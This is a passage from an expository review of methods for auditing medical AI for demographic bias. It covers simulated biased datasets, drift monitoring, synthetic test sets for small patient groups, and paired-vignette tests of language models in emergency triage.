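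Where the designer plants the disparity also determines what an audit of the same records can detect:

| Where the disparity is | What the simulation changes | Consequence for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | How often the group has the condition | The gap may come from accurate predictions |
| Labels | Some of the group's cases appear as healthy patients | Unrecorded cases drop out of the sensitivity calculation |
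| Measurement | The group's readings shift, but its health does not | The outcomes are still true, so the audit can find the errors |
| Sampling | The group, or its sick members, become scarce | The estimates for that group become imprecise or skewed |

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) planted disparities of several of these kinds. They used summary statistics for a glaucoma prediction task to generate a baseline dataset with no dominant bias. To create label bias, they altered outcomes close to the decision boundary. For measurement bias they shifted one group's feature values, and for sampling bias they made a group rare and its positive outcomes even rarer. They then tested methods for reducing the gaps. Single methods reduced the equalized odds difference by 0.018 on average, while combinations reduced it by 0.033 but lowered accuracy by about two percentage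 points.

Those results are less impressive than they sound, because the team built each dataset to suit a particular method. The methods mostly failed on real records, which the team used to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Single methods reduced the equalized odds difference in only 22.3% of runs and raised it by 0.072 on average. Combinations reduced it in 26.2% of runs and raised it by 0.163 on average. This test was hard because the test patients came from other states and later years than the training patients, had strokes twice as often, and were 28% Black, compared with 9% in training. Some of the apparent harm may also be noise, since the test set contained perhaps 100 strokes among Black patients, divided between men and women. Still, success on simulated data is not enough reason for a hospital to choose a fix.

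Label errors seem to widen gaps between groups more than missing patients do. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, planted both problems in existing datasets and always tested on unaltered records. In a public collection of chest X-rays, the sensitivity gap between men and women was initially 0.01. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.06. Keeping the women but relabeling 20% of those with disease as healthy raised it to 0.09, and relabeling all of them raised it to 0.48.

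Ceccon and colleagues propose that a model can apply the false labels to women only if it can tell who is a woman. A classifier could identify women from these X-rays almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). In a dataset of criminal defendants, where the features revealed race much less clearly (AUC 0.69), the same relabeling did not significantly change the gap. The large effects were visible only because the test labels were clean, and a hospital that underdiagnoses women could not count on having clean labels.

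### An audit tested to the point of failure

The KAISEN benchmark of Roy and colleagues is a more thorough simulation. It covers 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients for each, and 15 patient characteristics, including race, sex, age, insurance, income, language and housing. Each patient first receives a hidden socioeconomic score whose average depends on race. Income, education and neighborhood deprivation follow from that score, and insurance follows from the score and age, so that disadvantages cluster as they do in real populations. The chance of disease is then:

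chance of disease = σ(c·x + 0.6 × g + ε)

The function σ converts log-odds to a probability, as in the readmission example. The term c·x is a weighted sum of the clinical features, g is the effect of the patient's social circumstances, and ε is individual noise. The models never receive the 15 characteristics as inputs, but some clinical features are related to them.

Each simulated disease has three versions. The control includes only the social differences in true risk and about 4% random label errors. In the second version, the program sets the outcomes first and then inflates certain clinical features for the disadvantaged group, so the model relies on misleading readings while the true risks stay the same. The third version flips about 40% of uninsured patients' labels to imitate poor documentation. This design separates truth from records, which the readmission study does not, and includes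 a version with no planted disparity.

The audit found its largest gaps for neighborhood deprivation, income and insurance, with equalized odds differences between 0.51 and 0.54, and its smallest for sex, at 0.03. These sizes reflect the designers' choices, so they don't show which patients fare worst in real hospitals. The gap by race averaged 0.274 but was statistically significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the smaller gap by food security, 0.185, was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about 9 sick patients in the test data, and the smaller food-security group had 123. For groups of these sizes and an assumed rate of 30%, the formula given earlier yields a minimum detectable difference of 0.60 for race and 0.16 for food security.

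Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its own minimum detectable difference. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the number of diseases showing a significant gap, compared with 0.56 for the raw gap (1 would mean identical orderings). The age gap of 0.113 was not significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable difference was 0.33, so the audit could not have reliably found a gap of that size. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about 3 sick patients and the minimum detectable difference was 1.02, which is larger than any possible gap. The team did not test those combinations.

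The ratio works better for ranking characteristics than as a pass-fail threshold. Twelve of the 15 gaps were smaller than their minimum detectable difference, yet most of those were still significant, probably because the significance test pooled three simulated populations and also counted differences in false alarms, which involve far more patients. The paper does not report how often the test found gaps in the control version, so the test's rate of spurious findings is unknown, as it is for the readmission study.

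KAISEN also compared two ways of correcting a model after training. The first sets a separate flagging threshold for each insurance group, chosen to reduce the equalized odds difference while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. On patients not used to choose the thresholds, it reduced the difference in all 48 runs (16 diseases in three simulated populations each), from an average of 0.509 to 0.224. The second, Platt scaling, adjusts each group's scores so that predicted risks match observed outcomes. It improved calibration in 33 runs, but it reduced the equalized odds difference in only 19 and increased it in 28.

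The perfect record over 48 runs is limited evidence because all of them came from the same simulation, which distorted one group's scores in a way that a separate threshold can largely undo. FairSelect's results on stroke patients are another reason for caution. To use separate thresholds, a hospital would also need to know each patient's insurance when the model runs, and to justify flagging one patient but not another with the same score.

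### A diagnostic that failed silently

Roy and colleagues built a two-part diagnostic to identify the cause of a gap found by an audit. The first part replaces suspect features in the disadvantaged group with the reference group's values and measures how far the predictions move. The second part measures how far predictions are from recorded outcomes in that group, compared with everyone else. The diagnostic then subtracts the matched control's result from each measurement. If both excesses are near zero, it reports no material disparity. Otherwise, it attributes the gap to the model if the first excess is at least as large as the second, and to the labels if it is smaller.

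The diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases that had at most one cause and in which the team had supplied the right features. When the team planted both causes at once, the diagnostic named only one of them each time, attributing the disparity to the model in 21 of 48 cases and to the labels in 27. In another 48 cases, the model caused the disparity but the team gave the diagnostic unrelated features to examine. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these and attributed the disparity to the labels in 12. It never identified the model as the cause, and its output contained no warning that anything had gone wrong.

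The 12 wrong attributions may be worse than the 36 false reassurances, because a hospital acting on them would clean its records while the faulty model stayed in use. The paper recommends choosing the suspect features before the audit, justifying them on clinical grounds and publishing them with the result, which would let readers see which features the audit had examined. A more basic problem would remain, because the diagnostic compares each case with a copy of the same population in which nothing was planted, and no hospital has such a copy of its own patients.

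### Watching for a gap that grows

A system can pass an audit and get worse later as patients or recording practices change. KAISEN watches for this with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. The monitor measures the equalized odds difference between two insurance groups in each successive batch of 1,200 patients and keeps a running total:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + S(t) − μ − κ)

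S(t) is the gap in batch t, and μ is the average gap over eight baseline batches. The allowance κ, set at 0.005, keeps tiny increases from adding to the total. The total, which never falls below zero, grows while the gap stays above its baseline level. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h.

Suppose the baseline gap is 0.20, the limit for the running total is 0.31, and the gap rises to 0.30 and stays there. Each batch adds 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.005 = 0.095 to the total, which reaches 0.38 at the fourth batch and sets off the alarm. By then the system has scored 4,800 patients under the worse conditions.

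Roy and colleagues set the limit at a multiple of the standard deviation of the baseline gaps, with a minimum of 0.15. In each of 48 runs they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores from batch 20 onward, so that the model missed more of that group's cases.

| Limit, in baseline standard deviations | Changes detected (of 48) | Average delay, in patients | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm (of 48) |
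|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | about 1,800 | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 | about 3,000 | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 | about 3,400 | 11 | 3 |

The delays exclude changes that the monitor never detected, which makes the strict limits look faster than they are. Overall, a stricter limit seems to miss a few more changes but raise many fewer false alarms, though the errors were spread unevenly across the three simulated populations. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another, which had the noisiest baseline. Because the limit depends on that noise, it was highest in the population where a change was hardest to detect.

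The false alarms may come from the short baseline. Chance alone moved the gap by about 0.05 from one batch to the next, so an average over eight batches has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance κ. If the baseline average is too low by that amount, the running total rises by about 0.013 per batch even when nothing has changed, and it will reach the limit in about 24 batches, or sooner by chance. Collecting more baseline batches would help. A hospital that copied its alarm limit from another hospital could also get false alarms, since the right limit depends on the noise in its own patient groups.

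### Planting disease and bias in brain scans

A designer can't write an X-ray or an MRI scan as an equation with four features. The SimBA tool (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images) instead starts from a real template, an average brain scan, and bends it. In Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, the team learned how brains vary in shape from 50 real scans and used those patterns to create 2,002 simulated people. It applied three separate deformations:

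- A change to the whole brain made each simulated person unique.
- A change to the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain, represented a disease. About half of the people had it.
- A change to another region marked membership of an invented group. It appeared in 70% of people with the disease and 30% of those without.

The group marker had no medical meaning. It stood for any visible feature that happens to be more common among sick patients, such as one that comes from a particular scanner. The team made three versions of every simulated person: one with no marker, one with the marker next to the disease region, and one with it on the other side of the brain. They then trained the same neural network on each version, from the same five random starting points, so any difference between versions had to come from the marker.

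With the marker next to the disease region, the network's sensitivity was 22 percentage points higher in the marked group than in the unmarked group, after subtracting the small difference in the version without markers. Its false alarm rate was 20 points higher. With the marker on the far side, the gaps were 17 points for sensitivity and 12 for false alarms. The network had evidently learned to treat the marker as a sign of disease.

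Overall accuracy rose from 84.8% without a marker to 87.7% with the near marker and 86.8% with the far one. In the simulated data, 70% of marked people had the disease, so the marker helped predict it, and the test data contained the same pattern. As in the readmission study, this result is ambiguous. The network is using valid information if the marker is associated with disease in the patients whom the hospital will treat, but it will fail elsewhere if the association exists only because of how the scans were collected. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which uses SimBA scans to test its own method, notes that real validation data often has the same biases as the training data. Testing a network on a random sample of the scans held back from training would not reveal the problem.

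The version without markers was useful when Stanley and colleagues tried three remedies. Reweighing, which gives rare combinations of group and disease more influence in training, brought the sensitivity gap to within a percentage point of zero. Unlearning, a second remedy, trained the network until it could identify the marked group no better than chance. With the near marker, however, a 12-point sensitivity gap remained, which an auditor would have missed by checking only whether the network could still recognize the group.

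The third remedy was to train separate networks for the two groups. These had a gap of about 23 points even on scans without any marker, so the marker could not have caused it. Nobody could have ruled the marker out using real scans. The gap arose because one group's network learned from mostly diseased examples and the other's from mostly healthy ones.

These results come from one type of network, with one planted bias at a time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, argues that SimBA can represent biases only as local changes in shape or as artifacts in image brightness, while real scans contain many interacting biases. Reweighing may have worked so well because the team knew exactly which people carried the marker and there was no other bias to correct.

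A successor to SimBA gives the designer more exact control. SimBA's deformations look realistic but do not correspond to a set change in the size of a brain region. Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, introduced SCAR (Simulated Causal Representations), in which the user writes down how a characteristic affects a region's volume:

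d = α × A + ε

target volume = d × original volume

A is a characteristic such as age, α is the strength of its effect and ε is noise. The program then stretches or shrinks the region's boundary, adjusting the strength of the deformation until the volume matches the target. In five regions of different sizes, the average error ranged from 0.3% for a fluid-filled ventricle to 2.7% for the small amygdala. Neighboring regions changed slightly, because a part of the brain that grows inside a fixed skull must displace others.

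Libert-Scott and colleagues have used SCAR to test algorithms that try to infer causes from data, but not yet for fairness audits. When one characteristic affected one brain region, all five algorithms found the true link, but about 90% of the links reported by one of them were false. A fairness study could use SCAR to give men and women different volumes in one region and a disease effect of known size in another. An auditor could then vary the two independently and measure how much of a gap came from each.

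## Generated test sets for groups with too few real patients

The simulations described so far tested audit methods. Artificial patients can also test a real system, such as a classifier a hospital has bought, when a group has too few real patients to measure how well the system serves them. A synthetic test set is a collection of artificial records or images that an auditor uses to evaluate a system rather than train it.

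There are two main ways to generate a test set. A learned generator is a model trained on real patient data that produces new examples on request, such as a chest X-ray of an Asian woman over 80. A physical simulation builds anatomy from measurements and equations, then calculates what a scanner would record. The generator can produce examples for any group labeled in its training data, but those examples may misrepresent the group. The simulation gives exact control over whatever its designers have modeled, but so far they have modeled tissue and lesions much more than race, language or insurance.

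### Borrowing from other patients

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, introduced 3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. The auditor trains a generator on the real test set, requests many more records from the small group, and runs the system on those.

The generator has no information beyond what is in the test set, so the gain for a small group comes from patients in the other groups. Suppose low blood pressure predicts death in much the same way in every ethnic group. A generator can learn that relation from thousands of records and apply it to a group with only a dozen. If the relation is different in that group, the synthetic patients will be wrong.

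So the auditor trades noise for bias. By the interval formula given earlier, a sensitivity of s measured on n real cases has a typical error of √[s(1 − s)/n]. If the generator distorts the measured sensitivity by an amount b, producing more synthetic patients will not bring the error below b. Real data is therefore the better choice once

n > s(1 − s)/b²

For a sensitivity of 80%, a generator that is off by 10 percentage points is less accurate than real data once there are more than 16 real cases. The threshold rises to 64 cases if the generator is off by 5 points, and to 400 if it is off by 2. Nobody can measure this error, b, for a rare group without real patients to compare against.

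van Breugel and colleagues tried the method on five medical and financial datasets, using a large set of unused real records as the reference. For groups defined by two characteristics, estimates from the real test set were off by 20.3 on average and estimates from synthetic records by 11.9 (apparently percentage points of accuracy). That is a big improvement, but an error of 12 points could still hide the 10-point gap in the invented hospital. Adding the synthetic records to the real ones helped almost consistently.

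The team estimated uncertainty by training five or ten generators from different random starting points and measuring how much the results varied. The resulting intervals were narrower than conventional ones and contained the reference value more often. However, all the generators learn from the same patients, so the intervals leave out any error the generators share. The paper also warns that the method may fail for groups with only a handful of records, where an auditor would most want to use it.

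The same generator can produce a population with a different mix of patients. Given some characteristics of British cancer patients, a generator trained on US records estimated several models' accuracy in Britain with an average error of 0.023. Assuming that the models would be as accurate in Britain as in the US gave an error of 0.258.

### When the reference data trained the generator

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to intensive care. The study used two US databases, MIMIC-III (38,129 patients) and eICU (113,380). Each record had 24 hourly readings of four vital signs, with markers for missing values. The systems under test predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care or stay more than three days.

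The team divided patients into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. Within each subgroup, it used 80% of the patients to calculate a reference AUC and the other 20% to represent the small test set a hospital might have. The generator then produced a synthetic group as large as the reference group. The errors below are average differences from the reference AUC.

| Database and prediction | Error, small real test | Error, synthetic test | Subgroups where synthetic was closer |
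|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The synthetic records reduced the average error by 33% to 43%. (The percentages in the last column are consistent with 25 subgroups but not with 32, so some subgroups probably had too few outcomes to count.) The results in the table come from a generator trained with two extra penalties, one of which pushes the synthetic data to match the overall distribution of the real data. Without the penalties, the generator beat the small real test in fewer than half of the eICU subgroups.

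A generator that makes good training data may still make poor test data. In predicting deaths in the eICU dataset, models trained on one generator's records performed almost as well on real patients as models trained on real records, with an AUC difference of 0.003. When the same records served as a test set, the measured AUC was off by 0.019. The paper's explanation is that generators smooth out unusual patients, and only a model still in training can adapt to the smoothed data.

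A serious weakness of the design is that the reference patients and the small test set both came from the 45% of patients used to train the generator. The systems under test were trained on a different 45%, so a hospital in this position could have tested its system directly on the generator's training patients and obtained the reference values. The study shows that the generator can reproduce results for patients it was trained on, which is useful if privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing their data. It is much weaker evidence that a generator can make up for patients the hospital never had.

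The same problem affects a study of chest CT scans, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026). The team adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, to produce a CT slice from a prompt that gives age, sex and COVID-19 status. It then ran classifiers that separate COVID-19 from normal scans on three test sets:

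- a small real set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients, standing in for what a hospital would have;
- a large real set of 71,037 slices from 746 patients, which served as the reference;
- a synthetic set with the size and patient mix of the reference.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct and incorrect results for sick and healthy patients in one number (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The team divided patients by sex and five age bands into ten subgroups, and could rank seven of them. The ranking from the synthetic set matched the reference, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the small real set. For sensitivity, the correlations were 1.00 for the synthetic set and 0.68 for the small real set.

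The synthetic set was less successful at estimating how well the classifiers did in each subgroup. Where the small real set had fewer than 1,500 slices, the average error in the coefficient was 0.081 for synthetic images and 0.183 for real ones. In larger subgroups the real images did better, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for synthetic ones. Each patient in the small set contributed about 90 slices, so 1,500 slices corresponds to roughly 17 people. The small set had fewer than 200 slices from female patients under 20, perhaps from two people, so its estimate for that group is easy to improve on.

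Two details in the paper make the perfect ranking less convincing. The first is that a separate classifier recognized the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images, where guessing would give 20%. It recognized the requested sex in about 85%. Because the subgroups combine sex and age, many images may not match their subgroup label. Some of the apparent mismatches could be errors by the age classifier, since the paper does not give its accuracy on real scans.

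The training and reference data also overlap. The generator trained on a partition of 62,829 slices. To create the reference, the team combined that partition with 24,969 slices chosen to include more patients from uncommon groups, then split the combined set by patient. At least 46,068 of the 71,037 reference slices, or 65%, must therefore have been in the generator's training data. The paper describes both steps but does not list the overlap among its limitations.

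The overlap might even explain how a generator that controls age poorly could rank age groups perfectly. If a prompt for a rare group returns near-copies of images from the group's few patients, the classifiers will make similar errors on the copies and the originals. Searching for the real image closest to each synthetic one is the obvious check, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave it to future work.

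### A test with separate reference patients

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the overlap. The researchers trained the generator on 31,694 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. They kept another 28,174 as a reference and did not use them for the generator or the classifier under test. They compared results in 27 combinations of age, sex and race, using AUC averaged over 14 labels.

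The small real test set had 6 to 47 images for each of the nine rarest combinations, and its average error there was 0.074. The error for CompDiff's images was 0.023, 69% less. In the nine combinations with the most patients, real images had a lower error than CompDiff's, 0.010 against 0.038. In the middle nine, an older generator called FairDiffusion had a lower error than CompDiff, 0.016 against 0.028.

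For Asian women aged 60 to 80, for example, the small test set's 51 images gave an AUC of 0.878, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.93. The reference value, from 211 images, was 0.783, and CompDiff's images gave 0.777. An auditor with only the small set would have thought the classifier much better for these women than it apparently was.

This is the best evidence so far that a generator can help with rare groups, though it comes from a single classifier. The reference is also rather small for the rarest groups. Its 95% intervals there averaged 0.095 in width, so even a perfect estimate would differ from the reference by about 0.02 on average. CompDiff's error of 0.023 is too close to 0.02 for this reference to show how accurate CompDiff is.

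The results were worse for missed disease. On a synthetic copy of the whole test set, the error in AUC over eight labels was only 0.010, but the error in the underdiagnosis rate (the share of diseased images that the classifier marked as having no finding) was 9.7 percentage points. With the two older generators, the error in that rate was 23.5 and 28.4 points. A hospital could not rely on any of these figures to tell whether a system misses more cases in one group.

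The older generators put age, sex and race into the same text prompt as the clinical description, whereas CompDiff encodes each characteristic separately and then combines them. This means it can try to generate images of a group absent from its training data by combining characteristics that are present. To test this, the team removed the eight rarest combinations from the training data in one experiment and the next eight in another. They then used a standard measure of distance between image features to compare the generated images with real images of the missing groups. CompDiff had the smallest average distance for all 16 groups.

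Two radiologists also rated images of the missing groups without knowing which were real. They gave CompDiff's images 4.17 out of 5 for realism and real images 4.92, and chose the real image as the most realistic in 11 of the 12 sets that contained one. They judged anatomy and agreement with the clinical description, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether an image resembled a patient from the stated group. The team did not test whether images of a missing group give the right audit result, which a hospital with no patients in that group would need to know.

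Choosing a generator by image quality alone could favor one that ignores the requested patient group. When Ibrahim and colleagues removed age, sex and race from the prompt, the images became more realistic by the standard distance (70.9, compared with 94.5 when the prompt included these details), but their sex matched the intended one only 52% of the time. The team accepted only versions of the generator whose images matched the requested sex at least 98% of the time and race at least 92%, with a typical age error of no more than ten years.

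They also caution against reading too much into the race figure. A classifier that recognizes race labels may be relying on features of the hospital, its equipment or the diseases common among its patients. A generator can copy those features and pass the check without accurately representing the group at other hospitals.

### Building a breast and imaging it

Physical simulation produces images without training a model on patient images. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built several such simulations, mostly for breast X-rays. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a set of about 45,000 mammograms made from 1,200 digital breasts.

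The program first builds a breast from fat, glandular tissue and other parts, with random variation in shape. A mechanical model compresses it as a mammography machine would. The program inserts a mass at a plausible site in half the breasts. It then follows simulated X-ray photons through the tissue to a digital copy of a commercial detector. The designers know where every mass is, and they can image the same breast at five radiation doses, which would be unethical with a patient.

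M-SYNTH varies breast density (the proportion of glandular tissue, in four categories), the size and density of the mass, and the radiation dose. Models detected larger and denser masses more easily and generally did worst in dense breasts, as doctors would expect. Dose made little difference. A model trained on 410 real mammograms scored lower on the simulated images than models trained on M-SYNTH, but showed similar trends. Each test condition had only 50 images, so small differences may be due to chance.

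*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. Its 9,000 paired examples, half with a lesion, showed the same trends for breast density, lesion size and lesion density. Such a set is useful when real examples are scarce. The real collection used for comparison had over 80,000 images, but only 98 images of very dense breasts had a lesion, and 31 of those remained for testing after some were set aside for training and tuning.

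Wiedeman and colleagues argue that simulation can isolate the cause of a difference in performance because other factors stay the same. This holds for lesion size but less so for breast density, because the simulated dense breasts are also smaller, in line with population statistics. M-SYNTH compresses them to 3.5 cm, compared with 6 cm for fatty breasts, so if a model does worse on dense breasts, thickness could be part of the reason.

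Neither dataset includes age, race or any other demographic characteristic. To estimate accuracy for demographic groups, an auditor would need to know how breast density is distributed in each one. Suppose a system finds 90% of cancers in less dense breasts and 70% in dense ones. If 40% of the cancers in one group and 60% in another occur in dense breasts, the expected sensitivities are 82% and 78%, a gap of four percentage points. This calculation covers only the part of the gap that comes from density. If the groups also differ in tumor type or equipment quality, the simulation will not show the effect unless somebody has modeled those differences too.

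Skin images allow a more direct approach because skin tone is visible in them. *S-SYNTH* (Kim et al., 2024) simulates skin with different amounts of pigment and blood to test how well models trained on real photographs outline lesions across skin tones. The simulation doesn't represent any specific disease, so it can't show whether a system misses more melanomas on dark skin. FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* lists simulated CT test objects in a range of diameters, which help developers check whether software that removes noise from scans also works on children's smaller bodies.

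T-SYNTH's simulated breasts also leave out much of what happens in real ones, including calcifications, the tiny mineral deposits that can be a sign of cancer. Its images look different from those of commercial machines, whose processing software is secret. Sizikova and colleagues acknowledge that tests on simulated images may not indicate absolute performance in practice. The FDA, which includes T-SYNTH in its catalog, says it has not evaluated whether the catalog's tools are suitable for any specific use, so a vendor's good result on one of these datasets is not an FDA endorsement.

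### Blending real X-rays

DRAGen, another FDA tool, creates artificial images without a generator or a model of anatomy. It takes three real images from the same subgroup and blends them:

virtual image = a × image 1 + b × image 2 + c × image 3

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and the tool varies them to produce many blends. The auditor counts how often the system assigns the blends to each class, because a blend of three chest X-rays is not a realistic patient and has no true diagnosis from which to calculate sensitivity. If the system often classifies blends of sick patients as healthy but rarely classifies blends of healthy patients as sick, then "healthy" is its preferred class. The idea is that the system will also tend to choose this class for patients unlike those in its training data.

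Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, tested this with models that identified sex, race, age group or COVID-19 status from chest X-rays. They trained the models only on X-rays from Black and White patients in their 40s and 60s. They set each threshold so that the two kinds of error were about equally common, then blended the images within sets of three, using 50 sets from each of 16 subgroups. The preferred classes were female, White, 60s and COVID-negative.

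The prediction was right for COVID-19. Among patients from familiar groups, the models were correct for about 64% of both positive and negative cases. Among patients from unfamiliar groups, they were correct for 76% of negative cases but only 57% of positive ones, so they missed 43% of infections instead of 36%. A similar imbalance appeared for sex. For race, the prediction was wrong when only the age group was unfamiliar, since the models were correct for 79% of Black patients and 77% of White patients. When patients belonged to neither race, the models labeled 71% of them White.

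The study by Burgon and colleagues is better evidence about new age groups than about new racial groups. Of roughly 7,800 patients in unfamiliar groups, only 306 were neither Black nor White, so nearly all of the rest differed from the training patients only in age. These counts cast doubt on Burgon and colleagues' suggestion that the models struggled when age and race were both unfamiliar.

A preferred class is also a property of the whole system. A hospital might learn from DRAGen that a system will probably miss disease in unfamiliar patients, but the tool does not estimate how often this will happen in any one group. Its developers also say it can't rank two systems by how well they will perform on new patients. According to the FDA's September 2025 page for the tool, nobody yet knows how many images per subgroup it needs to be reliable.

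### Validating a synthetic test set

Synthetic data can reproduce or conceal bias, as Alberola and colleagues warned. Wiedeman and colleagues add that synthetic data is most needed where such bias exists.

Suppose a system detects 95% of cases with typical symptoms and 45% of cases with unusual ones. In the main group, 10% of cases are unusual, so the system's sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. In a minority group, 30% are unusual, and sensitivity is 80%. A generator trained on few minority patients may give them the main group's share of unusual cases. Sensitivity on the synthetic test will then be 90% for both groups. Generating 10,000 more patients will narrow the confidence interval for the minority group, but the estimate will still be 10 percentage points too high.

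A generated test set can also make an audit report a disparity that does not exist. If the generator produces poor images of a rare group, the system may fail because of flaws that real images don't have. In the CT study, the classifiers scored slightly lower on synthetic images than on real ones overall.

A hospital should ask the supplier of a synthetic test set to compare it with data from real patients, none of whose images were used to train or select the generator. If the generator was trained on real patients whose records are available and were not used to train the clinical system, the hospital should test the system on those patients instead.

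A very rare group may have no real patients to spare for a comparison. The supplier can then test the method on a common group. With 800 cases in the main group, for example, it could give the generator only 40, create a synthetic test set for that group, and compare the result with the other 760. It should repeat this with several groups and several random choices of the 40. If the typical error is as large as the gap the hospital wants to detect, the method has failed. A small error is less conclusive, because the rare group may differ from the others in ways that the common groups do not.

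The supplier should also show that the images match the requested group, by running the same age or sex classifier on real and synthetic images. An accuracy of 35% for age on synthetic images would be alarming if the classifier reached 80% on real ones, but uninformative if it reached only 40%. Clinicians who treat the group can check whether unusual presentations of disease appear among the synthetic patients in plausible numbers.

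The comparison should cover sensitivity and the false alarm rate at the threshold the hospital will use, because CompDiff was far off on missed disease even though its AUC was accurate. The hospital should set that threshold using real patients, because in the CT study, choosing a new threshold on the synthetic images made them look like a better substitute for real ones than they were.

The audit should report the real and synthetic results side by side, with the number of real patients in each group and how much the synthetic results vary between several generators. If the synthetic results suggest a gap in accuracy for a group, the hospital has a reason to collect more real cases from that group first. If they suggest no gap but there are too few real patients to confirm this, the hospital should record the group as unresolved.

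## The same patient with a different identity

Because a language model works from text, an auditor can give it one patient's case, change a few words about who the patient is, and compare the two answers. A case description used this way is called a paired vignette. This is a more direct test than comparing groups of different people, where differences in how sick the groups are can distort the result. It also helps when a group may have too few patients to compare. A hospital with almost no Hispanic patients over 80 can still test how a model responds to a description of one.

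### Building a pair

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built pairs of patient cases to test for gender bias in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In one pair, Keisha is a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, rapid breathing and a pain score of 8, and DeShawn is a 59-year-old man with the same complaint, vital signs and medications. The model gives each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

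The clinical details came from real emergency visits to a Boston hospital, recorded in the MIMIC-IV-ED research database. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added names from lists of 20 for each combination of gender and race. They drew both names in a pair from the lists for the patient's recorded race, so that changing the gender would not also suggest a different race.

Other studies change a label instead of a name. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) changed "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male" and changed nothing else. A label makes it clear what the model is responding to, whereas a name may also suggest a patient's age, class or religion. Some studies vary several characteristics together. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, combined two options each for sex, ethnicity, education, income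 and insurance to make 32 versions of every case.

When sex or ancestry matters medically, two different answers may both be right. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from the start and left another 22 cases unpaired because they involved sex-specific complaints, such as testicular or ovarian problems. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) listed in advance the combinations of patient characteristic and decision for which a difference would be clinically defensible.

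Such lists are unlikely to catch everything. EQUITRIAGE kept ordinary abdominal pain, which in a young woman can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that men can't have. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, acknowledge that sex may justify a different triage level, but they assume that the level should stay the same because the Index's guidelines have no separate rules for sex or race.

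The simplest result is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's decision changes. It counts changes in both directions, so it does not show whether the model favors anyone. To check for that, the auditor uses McNemar's test, a signed test that ignores the unchanged pairs and compares the number of flips in each direction. If identity has no effect, flips are equally likely in either direction, and a split of 65 to 35 or worse in 100 flips would happen by chance about once in 300 audits.

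### Two large tests

Omar, Soffer and colleagues, in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social or demographic background but kept the clinical details the same. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, which ran the study. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

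*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. A sixfold difference across so many cases is far too large to be due to chance.

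EQUITRIAGE looked in more detail at one characteristic, gender, and one decision, how urgent the case is. Young and Matthews ran 9,346 pairs through five models with four prompts, for 374,275 evaluations in all. The table gives the results for the standard prompt. The ratio is the number of flips that made the woman's version less urgent divided by the number that made the man's version less urgent. The net shift, calculated here from the flip rate and the ratio, is the difference between those two numbers as a share of all pairs.

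| Model | Flip rate | Ratio (95% interval) | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 points, woman less urgent |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 points, woman less urgent |
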